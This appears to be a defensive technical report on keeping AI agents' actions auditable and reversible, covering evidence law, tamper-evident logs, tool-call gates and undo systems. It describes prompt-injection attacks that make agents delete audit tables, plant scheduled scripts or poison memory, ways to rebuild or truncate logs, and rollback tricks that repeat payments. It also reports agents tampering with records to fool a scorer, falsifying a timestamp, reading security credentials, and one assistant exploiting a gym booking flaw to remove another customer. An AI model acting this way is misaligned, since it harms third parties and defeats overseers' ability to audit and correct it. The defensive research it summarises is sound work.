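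Under the breach rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, an organisation must treat an improper use or disclosure of unsecured patient information as a breach unless it can demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised. One factor in that assessment is whether anyone obtained or viewed the information. A complete access log could show that a compromised agent never opened a patient's file. Without that log, a hospital may have to notify every patient whose file the agent could have opened.

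### Lost evidence in US courts

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court can do about lost electronic evidence. It applies when a party should have preserved the evidence for a current or expected lawsuit but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the lost evidence can't be restored or replaced. If an agent deletes its own log but the database provider has an equivalent record, the rule's penalties may not apply.

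If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to correct that harm, such as letting the other side tell the jury about the missing log. The court can impose the most severe penalties only if it finds that the party that lost the log acted "with the intent to deprive another party of the information's use", and even extreme carelessness does not meet that standard. If the court finds that intent, it can presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

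#### Whose intent counts

The rule refers to a party's intent, and an AI agent is not a party to the lawsuit. When an agent has deleted a log, the court therefore has to look at what people knew and did.

If an outside attacker made the agent delete the log, the attacker's intent is not the company's. The official notes to the rule give a malicious software attack as an example of a loss outside a party's control, but add that courts may need to consider whether the party knew of such risks and protected against them. In May 2026, six government agencies advised organisations to stop agents from writing to logs, which makes it harder for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. A company that ignored the advice might have failed to take reasonable steps, but this alone would not prove that it intended to hide evidence.

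The same reasoning applies if an uncompromised agent deletes a log by mistake. It changes if an employee tells the agent to "clean up" the logs because a lawsuit is coming. The agent is then the employee's tool, and a court could treat the employee's intent as the company's if the employee was acting on its behalf. That would be harder to argue for a malicious insider working against the company.

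People can also show intent by letting an automatic process continue. In litigation over Google's app store, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which were automatically deleted after 24 hours. Google had left employees to decide which chats to save. The judge later told the jury in Epic Games' case that it could infer the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google. By analogy, a company that expects a lawsuit and knows its agent regularly deletes logs would take a serious risk by leaving the agent running unchanged.

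Sentences in an agent's transcript may look like proof of intent. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that considered deleting message files to reduce the evidence that it had seen a test answer it was not supposed to see. But in the cases they examined, the agents' stated reason for tampering with records was always to trick the automated scorer. That reasoning would not show an intent to keep evidence from an opponent in a lawsuit, even if a court attributed it to OpenAI.

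#### Logs that survive but are open to doubt

A company may also want to use its log to prove that something did not happen. Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows this if the company regularly recorded events of that kind, unless the other side shows that the circumstances make the record untrustworthy. Suppose a vendor says the procurement agent approved a price increase, and the company replies that its log contains no such approval. If the agent had permission to delete entries from that log, the vendor can argue that the missing entry proves nothing.

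## Keeping logs that an agent cannot change

The vendor in that dispute would have a much weaker argument if the agent had never been able to delete log entries. A company can prevent such deletions by storing the log where the agent has no rights over it. It can also use cryptography to check whether anyone else, such as an administrator or an attacker with an administrator's password, has changed the log.

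### Storing the log out of the agent's reach

The simplest protection is to send each entry to another computer as soon as the system writes it, and to give the agent's identity no permission to edit or delete anything there. If an attacker makes the agent wipe its local log, the copy survives. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a cryptographic scheme for computers that are often offline. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a computer with a fast, reliable and constant connection to a trusted machine doesn't need the scheme, because it can send its entries there.

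The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend isolating agents in enclaves, closed-off parts of a system, "with no write access to logs". Another program, such as the database or a gate that checks the agent's tool requests, then has to write the log. That program must be able to add entries but not change or remove old ones, and the agent must not be able to read the program's credential. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which had no attacker directing them, read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool from a store of secrets. A log server whose password was in the same store would have been little safer than a local log.

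Any delay in sending log entries gives an attacker time to erase them. If the agent's machine sends its log every 30 minutes, an attacker who gains administrator rights just before a transfer can erase almost 30 minutes of entries that exist nowhere else. Schneier and Kelsey say designers should set the interval according to how often they expect attackers to take over the machine.

The log server's own administrators may still be able to delete entries, and an attacker could steal their credentials. Write-once storage prevents anyone from deleting entries. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can't prevent deletion, so hardware is needed, such as a recordable CD, a write-once disk or a paper printout. Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

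Cloud storage services offer a software equivalent, often called a retention lock. The company chooses a period, such as one year, during which the service blocks anyone from changing or deleting a stored file. In the strictest mode, even the company's administrators can't shorten the period. The protection depends on the provider's software instead of the physics of a disk. The period has to be longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed, because an attacker with the right credentials can delete the file once the lock expires.

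### Holding requests to delete logs

Under the six agencies' rule, a person must approve any request to delete logs. In their patching scenario, the agent would install the patch, but the insider's clean-up request would wait for approval. The reviewer should see exactly which files would be deleted and who asked for the deletion, and must be someone other than the requester.

A hold that looks only for obvious deletion requests is easy to avoid. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. Text hidden in the feedback makes the agent send a database query that reads the list of users and then deletes the table containing the audit log. A hold on a tool named "delete log" would miss this query, as well as any command that switches logging off or shortens how long the system keeps entries. The database should therefore refuse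 all such commands from the agent's credential, so the log survives even if the hold fails.

Companies eventually need to delete old logs. If the log system deletes expired entries automatically, the agent has no routine reason to delete any, and staff can treat any deletion request from it as suspicious. These requests should be rare enough for reviewers to read each one carefully.

### Hash chains

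A tamper-evident log is one built so that people can detect a later change or deletion. The usual method is to link each entry to the one before it with a hash. For entry *m*ᵢ, the program calculates

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, *h*₀. Suppose the procurement agent's log has three entries:

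- *m*₁: 09:00, vendor 114, new address
- *m*₂: 09:05, vendor 207, new bank account
- *m*₃: 09:12, vendor 318, contract extended

An attacker rewrites the second entry as "new phone number" to hide the bank account change. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| *m*₁ | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| *m*₂ | b27c | 81e0 |
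| *m*₃ | 60d5 | c94b |

If the attacker changes only the text, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 81e0, but the log still contains b27c. If the attacker replaces that hash too, the third one no longer matches, because its calculation included b27c. Replacing the third hash causes a mismatch at the fourth, and so on through the rest of the log.

However, an attacker who controls the whole log can keep replacing hashes until the end of the chain. Once the attacker replaces 60d5 with c94b, every link is correct. This takes very little time. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate for agents' tool requests that adds a record to its hash chain in 0.73 microseconds. At that speed, an attacker could rebuild a chain of 1,840 entries in about 1.3 milliseconds and one of a million entries in under a second.

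To detect a rebuilt chain, the auditor needs a copy of the latest hash that the attacker couldn't change. If the company saved 60d5 on another system, the rebuilt chain fails the comparison because it ends in c94b. A real hash made with SHA-256, a common hash function, is 32 bytes. Saving one every hour adds only 768 bytes a day, so a company could even print the hashes.

A saved hash shows an auditor that someone changed the log. With hourly hashes, the auditor can narrow the change down to the hour of the first mismatch, but still needs a full copy of the log to recover the original entry.

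### Detecting a log with its end cut off

Deleting the newest entries is easier than changing an old one. If the attacker removes *m*₃ and its hash, the first two links are still correct and the log looks complete with two entries. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because there is no gap between 1 and 2. The auditor needs evidence from elsewhere that a third entry existed. If the company saved "entry 3, hash 60d5" on another system, the auditor can see that the entry is missing.

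A crash can have the same effect without an attacker. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a gate that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and records its decisions in a hash chain. In one experiment, Shaw set the database to confirm each record before it was safely on disk, then crashed the database. Over five runs, the chains lost seven decisions that the gate had already announced, at least one in each run. Every chain still passed verification, and Shaw found the losses only by comparing the chains with a separate list of the answers each client had received.

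In its normal design, the gate gives a decision only after the database has saved the record to disk. Shaw tested this design in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage. Among 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client had a record. The gate's operator was honest in these tests, and Shaw notes that a malicious one could delete the newest records before a signed checkpoint covered them. At times, several hundred records were not yet covered.

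With the safer design, an agent that waits for a record has to stop when the log is unavailable. Companies can instead let calls go ahead and mark them as unchecked by the gate, which is the default in the product Shaw tested. This setting suits an agent that only reads public web pages, but if an agent approves payments, an attacker could make the log fail to gain a period without checks.

Some records also described calls that may never have happened. The gate recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived too late to use. An entry in such a log shows only that the gate allowed an action, so an investigator has to check the database or other system that would have carried it out to confirm that it took place.

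### Keys that change after every entry

A computer that can't contact another system all the time needs some protection between contacts. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme gives it a secret key that changes after every entry:

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ)

The computer uses the current key to calculate a message authentication code, a short string that nobody can produce without the key, and stores it with the entry's hash. It then calculates the next key and permanently erases the old one. A trusted machine keeps a copy of the first key, so it can recalculate the later keys and check every code.

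The protection comes from the hash function, which is easy to calculate forwards but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose an attacker takes over the logging computer after entry 1,000 and finds key 1,001. The attacker can calculate every later key but no earlier one, so if they change entry 900, the trusted machine will find that the entry's code is wrong.

The trusted machine can also detect that entries have been deleted from the end of the log, provided it eventually checks the log. An attacker who deletes entries 901 to 1,000 can't write a believable replacement without key 901, which the computer has erased. Leaving the log to end at entry 900 would also be detectable, because a properly finished log has a closing record, and the attacker would need key 901 to write one there.

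Entries written after the takeover have no such protection, because the attacker has the current key and can make the computer write anything with a valid code. Even the last entry before the takeover is at risk if the attacker arrives before the computer erases that entry's key. The scheme also fails if an old key survives, for example in a backup of the computer's memory.

Log entries are protected from undetected changes if they were written before the attacker took over the computer that keeps the log, which may happen later than the takeover of the agent. Suppose an attacker controls the procurement agent through prompt injection from day 1 but gains administrator rights on the logging computer only on day 5. The attacker cannot change the log entries for the first four days' false edits, about 13 of the 40, without being detected, but can leave the other 27 edits out of the log or describe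 them falsely.

Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that computers regularly record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. An attacker would then have to rewrite the other logs too in order to rewrite one without detection. This could suit a company with many agents on separate machines, although it helps less if one administrator account controls all the machines.

### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain takes longer as the log grows. Suppose an auditor has the latest hash of a million-entry log and wants to confirm that one early entry is genuine. The auditor has to recalculate every hash from that entry to the end, which could be almost a million hashes.

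A Merkle tree shortens the work by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the program first hashes each one. It then calculates

*left* = H(H(*m*₁) ‖ H(*m*₂))

*right* = H(H(*m*₃) ‖ H(*m*₄))

*root* = H(*left* ‖ *right*)

The root depends on all four entries. To prove that *m*₃ is in the log, the log server sends the auditor *m*₃ and two hashes, H(*m*₄) and *left*. The auditor hashes *m*₃, combines the result with H(*m*₄) to get *right*, and combines *left* with *right* to get the root. If this matches the root the auditor already had, *m*₃ is genuine.

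The proof that an entry is in the log needs one more hash each time the number of entries doubles. A million is about 2²⁰, so a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach tested a log of 80 million events in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their prototype's proof took up 3 KB, while they estimate that a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove the same thing.

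Their tree can also prove that a new version of the log contains everything in an older one. Suppose an auditor saved the root on Monday. On Tuesday, an attacker restores the log to its Sunday state and adds different entries. The new tree may be internally consistent, but the log server can't produce a valid proof connecting it to Monday's root. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes the same danger from the log's owner, who could add an entry today and remove it tomorrow.

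These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log server may be completely dishonest but that at least one auditor is honest. The auditors also have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest server could show each one a different version of the log. A company's auditor could be a small program run by another department or an outside firm, with credentials that neither the agent nor the log's administrators have.

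### A scale for log protection

Nian and colleagues, who set out the five conditions for a defensible audit, grade the protection of an agent's log on a scale from 0 to 3. The last column of the table below adds a way to defeat each level.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with write access can change entries undetected |
| 1 | Append-only: the system allows new entries but no deletion or reordering | Someone who controls the storage can remove the restriction |
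| 2 | Hash-chained | Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain if there is no outside copy of the latest hash |
| 3 | Signed, so that outsiders can check the log | Someone with the signing key can sign false entries |

Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographic protection in only two of the approaches they surveyed. The scale is useful for comparing products, but it doesn't account for where the log and the signing key are kept. A signed log on the agent's own machine reaches level 3, but an attacker with administrator rights on that machine could use the key or delete the whole file. A plain append-only log run by another company reaches only level 1, though it could be much safer from that attacker.

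### The test of Aegis

Nian and colleagues rate Aegis, the tool-call gate by Yuan, Su and Zhao, at level 3. Aegis intercepts each tool request before it runs and extracts all the text in it, including text nested inside other data. It compares this text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, then checks the request against the company's rules. It can allow the request, block it or pause the agent until a person decides. It signs a record of each decision and adds the record to a hash chain.

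Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 attacks chosen by the researchers | Blocked all 48 |
| 500 harmless tool calls | Wrongly flagged 6 (1.2%) |
| Delay over 1,000 tool calls | Median 8.3 ms; 99% took no more than 23.1 ms |

The most convincing result is the short delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice it, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. But the researchers ran everything on a local system, and a gate in a distant data centre would be slower.

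The perfect score against attacks is much weaker evidence. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of all attacks, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of blocking all 48. The sample was not random, because the researchers took the attacks from documented techniques, and Aegis looks for patterns of the same well-known kinds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants.

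The procurement agent would trigger a manageable number of false alarms, about two a day at a rate of 1.2%, if each of its 150 daily edits takes one tool call. All six false alarms in the test came from legitimate database queries containing "or" conditions, which resemble a common attack, so an agent that writes many such queries would trigger more.

Aegis would probably allow the attack in the running example, because a request to replace one valid-looking account number with another contains no suspicious code and the agent has permission to make it. The gate would then record the fraudulent edit accurately and sign the record.

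In the published code's example of the hash chain, the hash covers the record's number, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, but there is no separate field for the gate's decision. Unless the tool-call field includes that decision, someone could change "block" to "allow" in a stored record without breaking the chain.

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, reports the same Aegis figures but does not independently confirm them. Yuan and Zhao co-wrote both papers, and the second repeats the first one's test.

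### Recording in the operating system's kernel

A gate records only the requests that pass through it. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not protect against calls that bypass its software. An agent that can run commands might write a script that deletes a file directly, and the gate would record at most the command that started the script.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, is harder to bypass. Every program needs it to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, so a recorder in the kernel can log the deletion no matter which program carried it out. But a busy computer can produce events faster than a secure log can store them. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents NITRO, a system that improved performance 10 to 25 times under heavy load and 2 to 10 times in realistic use, with almost no lost data.

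#### Connecting a delayed action to its cause

Kernel records show what happened but usually not why. For example, an attacker might make an agent write a script and schedule it to run every hour. After the agent shuts down, the computer's scheduler starts the script, which gives the attacker remote control of the machine. The kernel's records show that the scheduler started the script, but nothing in them connects it to the agent's earlier conversation.

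Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, built a tool to make this connection. It reads messages between the agent and the language model just before the computer encrypts them, or just after it decrypts them. It gives each new prompt a number, which the kernel attaches to the program that sent it. The number then spreads along with the agent's work:

1. When the program starts another program, the new one gets the same number.
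2. When a numbered program writes to a file, the file gets the number.
3. When any program later opens or runs that file, it gets the number too.

In the scheduler attack, the script therefore keeps the number of the prompt that led the agent to write it. When the scheduler runs the script an hour later, AgentLoupe gives the new program and its network connection the same number. An investigator can search for that number to find the original prompt.

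Bao and colleagues staged two attacks to test this. In the scheduler attack, AgentLoupe used 165 log entries to match the delayed network connection to the right conversation. In the other, one session of an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a file that agents read when they start, and a later session followed that instruction after an ordinary user request. AgentLoupe used 126 log entries to link the two sessions through the file.

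The tool slowed the agent down slightly. These are averages of five runs:

| Task | Without AgentLoupe | With AgentLoupe | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising a code repository | 167.1 s | 174.7 s | 4.5% |
| Writing a program | 100.4 s | 108.4 s | 8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 23.0 s | 24.8 s | 7.7% |

The method succeeded in two cases, which is too few to show how often it works. Bao and colleagues have not measured how many connections AgentLoupe misses or wrongly adds. Wrong connections are a serious risk, because a number that spreads to every file an agent touches could eventually link the agent to most of the computer. To limit this, AgentLoupe starts a new number for each independent prompt and records its link to the old number separately. Bao and colleagues use the design of an earlier tool, AgentSight, to explain why it would miss both attacks, but they leave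 a direct comparison for future work.

The numbers also exist only in one computer's kernel. If the procurement agent changes a bank account number in a database on another company's servers, AgentLoupe can record the connection to the database but can't follow the false account number into the payment program.

An attacker with full administrator rights can usually switch off a kernel recorder, so its entries must also be sent to another machine quickly. The risk is realistic because the agent that falsified a timestamp during OpenAI's training had such rights, although no attacker was involved.

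### False entries, personal data and cost

All these methods protect an entry from the moment the system writes it, even if the entry is false or misleading. That includes any entry that an attacker with a stolen key creates under the agent's name. A protected log is still valuable in such a case, because the attacker can't remove the evidence after the theft is discovered.

Write-once storage can also conflict with privacy law. The procurement agent's log may contain the bank details of self-employed traders, which the company may later have to delete. One solution is to store the details in a separate file, hash them together with a random value, and put only the hash in the log. The company can later delete the file and the random value, and the hash chain will still pass verification. Without the random value, someone could hash every possible account number until one matched.

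Deleting the details also destroys evidence, since investigators can no longer see the old account number. Nian and colleagues list redaction, encryption and hashed summaries as possible compromises, but do not establish which of these leave enough detail for an audit. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme restricts access without deleting anything. It encrypts each entry with its own key, so a company can let an auditor read only some kinds of entry. AgentLoupe needs particular care because it records the full text of prompts and responses, including any passwords in them.

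The processing capacity that secure logging needs depends mostly on what a company records. In Shaw's test on a laptop, one customer's gate could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second while keeping delays within half a second. At that rate, the procurement agent's 150 edits a day would take less than three seconds to process. A company with thousands of busy agents would need several chains or a faster design, because each chain can add only one record at a time.

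Transcripts take up far more space than decisions. If each of an agent's 150 daily edits produced a 2 MB transcript, the agent would generate 300 MB a day, or about 110 GB a year, and 1,000 such agents would generate about 110 TB a year. If the transcripts are under a retention lock, the company can't delete any of them early. A faulty or compromised agent could run up a large storage bill by filling the log with useless text, so the company should limit how much each agent can add.

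Crosby and Wallach's design reduces the volume safely by letting a log server delete old entries of an agreed kind and prove that it removed no others. A company might keep its short records of database edits for several years and its transcripts for only six months, which would save most of the space. If it discovered the attack after seven months, it could still find the 40 false edits, but it might never learn which email had caused them.

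## Making an agent's actions reversible

The company can use a protected log to identify the 40 contracts the attacker altered, but to restore them it needs copies of the original terms, saved before the agent made any changes. It can't take back an email that someone has already read, so it also has to decide which actions an agent may take without approval.

### Three classes of action

An action is reversible if a later action can restore exactly what was there before. Changing a vendor's bank account number is reversible if the system keeps the old number. A mistaken payment can usually only be compensated for. A refund returns the money, but the company was without it for a time and both transfers stay on record. Disclosing a password is irreversible because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

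*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines these classes formally. An action *a* is reversible if there is another action *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id

An action *a* is reversible if it has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹, so that carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves everything as it was. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some follow-up action leads to an acceptable result. It is irreversible if no such follow-up exists or if the follow-up would take too many resources.

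Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has saved the complete earlier state.
- Whoever has to undo the action can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

An action can become harder to undo over time. If an agent enters a false account number, the company can fully reverse the change until the next payment goes out. After that, correcting the number doesn't bring the money back.

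Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use, and split off actions that only a person or an outside process can repair:

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

By this count, 57% of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with help from AI. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, and only 75 ratings matched the drafts. Most of the others were stricter than the drafts. The review sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable, but Sufi rated only two tools restorable.

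You also can't reliably infer a tool's class from its name. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text, then reopened it. Text in a plain text box was recovered in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a formatted editor was lost in all three.

### The gym waiting list

On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about an AI assistant that removed a gym customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. No attacker was involved. According to *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026), the assistant was the agent software OpenClaw running Anthropic's Claude, and its user, Andrew, worked for an Australian AI company.

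A Chinese account of the original ABC News report, 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026), explains why the removal was permanent. Andrew, who was fourth on the list, asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. The assistant found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a place. It tested this by cancelling the first customer's place, which worked. Andrew told it to undo the change, but the software did check permissions when someone joined a list, so the customer would have to rejoin in person, at the back.

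The assistant knew who had been first, which was all the information it needed, but it didn't have permission to restore the list. The gym's staff might have been able to. Before giving an agent a tool, a company can test whether the agent's credential can restore a record as well as remove it.

### Snapshots and version history

A system with version history saves the old record before each edit and marks the edited one as current. To undo an edit, someone copies the old contents into a new version, so the history still shows the mistake. A snapshot preserves a whole disk or database as it was at one moment.

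*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for building undo into agent software. It argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. GoEX offered two kinds of undo. In one, it kept earlier versions or held a database transaction open until the user accepted the result. In the other, the language model wrote a reverse command for each action, and GoEX tested the pair in an isolated container. Reverse commands let other users keep working while the result is reviewed, but they depend on the model writing them correctly. They are therefore a poor defence against an attacker who controls the model and can have it write false ones.

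Research on agents still rarely includes ways to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

Restoring a snapshot can also destroy good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the later change in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit in all four. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In the running example, restoring a snapshot from before the attack would remove both the 40 false edits and the 1,800 genuine ones, which is why repairing an intrusion usually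 calls for selective undo.

Frequent snapshots used to be slow. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that saves only what has changed in an agent's files and running programs. On a set of coding tasks, the sandbox cut the share of time spent on saving and restoring from 39–51% to 1–2%.

Version history is safer if the system limits versions by age rather than by number. If it keeps only the last ten versions, an attacker can make the agent save a record ten more times and push the correct account number out of the history.

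### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the system hides a deleted record but keeps the data for a set period. Anyone with the right permission can restore the record until a separate process erases the data. Railway's 48-hour recovery period works this way.

The delay before deleted data is permanently erased has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a database on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay would end before most offices reopen on Monday. The agent's credential must also not allow it to shorten the delay or erase the hidden data early. Delayed deletion doesn't protect against overwriting, so the company also needs version history in case an attacker replaces every field with blanks instead of deleting the record.

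### Working on a copy

An agent can also work on a copy, so that its changes reach the real system only after a check. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that does this for a whole task:

1. Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a separate copy.
2. It puts emails and other outside actions in an outbox, where they wait.
3. It records which earlier results the agent used for each later step.
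4. At the end of the task, it checks all the changes and waiting actions together.
5. If they pass, Cordon applies the changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

Checking the whole task can reveal harm that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message may expose the key.

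Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of multi-step harm that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who knows its rules.

In rollback tests, Cordon discarded an agent's bad changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the work could then continue correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, the version-control tool most programmers use, left a median of 73 differences behind, and the work could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of 15 trials but failed when the agent had changed file permissions, which Git did not fully restore. A company that relies on Git to undo an agent's work could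 therefore recover the files but leave the wrong people with access to them.

Cordon can undo only actions that pass through it. It would also be of limited help against the procurement attack. One of its rules requires further validation before untrusted text can cause a sensitive change, which would catch an account number from a vendor's email. But genuine new account numbers arrive by email too, so someone would have to confirm each one with the vendor.

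Cordon's checks lengthened the average task from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds when every risky action was sent for approval and approved. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports a delay of about 1.8 seconds per operation for a simpler system based on file snapshots. At that rate, the procurement agent's 150 daily edits would take an extra four and a half minutes in total, a delay worth accepting to protect contracts.

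### Transactions

A database transaction groups several changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. Suppose the procurement agent adds a vendor, a contract and a first invoice in one transaction. If the invoice fails a check, the database discards the vendor and the contract too.

An agent's database changes can be rolled back only until the database commits the transaction, which makes them permanent. One database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested committed each update before returning a result to the agent, so a later rollback command had no effect.

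A single transaction usually can't cover several companies' systems. Developers can instead use a saga, a method from 1980s database research in which each step has its own compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) describes how the SagaLLM system prepares these actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. If an agent rents a server, books a delivery and then fails to place the order, the system cancels the delivery and then the server rental.

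Actions an agent takes through outside services can be reversed only if those services support it. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each service return undo instructions with every action, along with a deadline for using them. A task that uses three services with deadlines of 48 hours, 24 hours and 30 minutes can be fully undone only in the first 30 minutes. Some services might cancel the action but keep the payment.

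#### STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, applied transactions to agents that repair cloud systems. STRATUS records the system's state, lets an agent run up to 20 commands and then measures how serious the remaining faults are:

*μ* = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service guarantees and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* set how much each counts. If *μ* is no higher after a repair than before it, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest. For example, STRATUS keeps a repair that takes *μ* from 12 to 18 and then to 9, but reverses one that takes it from 15 to 30. It blocks commands it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

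The researchers tested three versions on 13 repair problems, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and no attacker:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 (69.2%) | 811.9 s | $0.877 |
| Retry without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,221.5 s | $0.929 |
| No retry | 2 (15.4%) | 72.6 s | $0.163 |

Undo made retrying much more useful, because failed repairs had often made the system harder to fix. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one that solved more problems on the first attempt would gain less from undo. STRATUS also lets only one agent make changes at a time, which would be hard to enforce in a busy office.

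The measure *μ* counts only visible faults. A false bank account number does not set off an alert or break a machine, so STRATUS would not undo it. This kind of automatic rollback protects much better against visible damage than against silent changes.

### How a rollback can repeat a payment

Many agent programs can return an agent to an earlier point after a crash. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how an attacker can exploit this to be paid twice:

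1. The program saves the agent's state.
2. The agent creates a reference number and pays Bob $500.
3. Bob, who controls the service that confirms receipts, sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent.
4. The program restores the saved state, in which the agent has not yet paid.
5. The agent pays again, but with a new reference number.

Banks can normally catch a repeated request because ordinary software resends the same reference. The language model generates a different one, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 instead of $500. Each further crash could send him another $500. Using a simulated bank, Zheng and colleagues got a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

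A rollback can also let someone reuse an approval. In another scenario, an employee gets a manager's permission to delete one customer's data, rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and has it delete a second customer's data. The reuse worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

Records of payments and used approvals have to stay outside the state that a rollback restores. A company could also have ordinary software derive the payment reference from the invoice number, so that a second attempt carries the same reference. Zheng and colleagues propose a separate program that compares each new request with earlier ones, but they have not yet built and tested it.

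*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing part of a conversation doesn't undo a file change or an outside request, and that a full rollback must also reverse what the agent wrote to memory. If a planted instruction stays in memory, the agent may repeat the attack as soon as it restarts. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its environment together but deliberately keeps information from failed attempts. Keeping that information helps after an ordinary mistake, but after a prompt injection it could preserve the attacker's text.

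### Human approval for irreversible steps

If an agent's action can't be undone, harm can only be prevented before the agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want a person to approve actions where a mistake would cause serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

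*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that organisations should judge reversibility by an action's consequences. Restoring a source file, for example, doesn't withdraw a software release that customers have already installed. The release therefore needs approval even if the file edit does not.

Too many requests lead to approval fatigue, in which reviewers start to approve everything without reading it. Waghmare and Sufi estimated the number of requests by applying different rules to recorded agent runs. They counted requests in 1,209 harmless runs, and checked 29 attacked runs in which they could identify the harmful action:

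| Rule for requesting approval | Requests in harmless runs | Harmful actions held |
|---|---|---|
| Only severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Based on reversibility and possible data leaks | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The last rule caught 11 more attacks than the second, with only nine more approval requests. It caught all 11 because it treated a web visit as a possible leak, since a web address can carry stolen data to the site's owner. The replay doesn't show whether reviewers would have refused the harmful actions. It also gives little evidence that better undo will greatly reduce approval requests, since saving copies of files before the agent added to them removed only one request from the harmless runs.

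Approving all 150 of the procurement agent's daily edits, at two minutes each, would take five hours. Reviewing only changes to bank details would take 12 minutes if there are six genuine ones a day. The attacker's three or four false account numbers would also be much easier to spot among those six than among 150 edits. The reviewer should call the vendor on the number in the signed contract, because a compromised agent could supply a false phone number along with the false account number.

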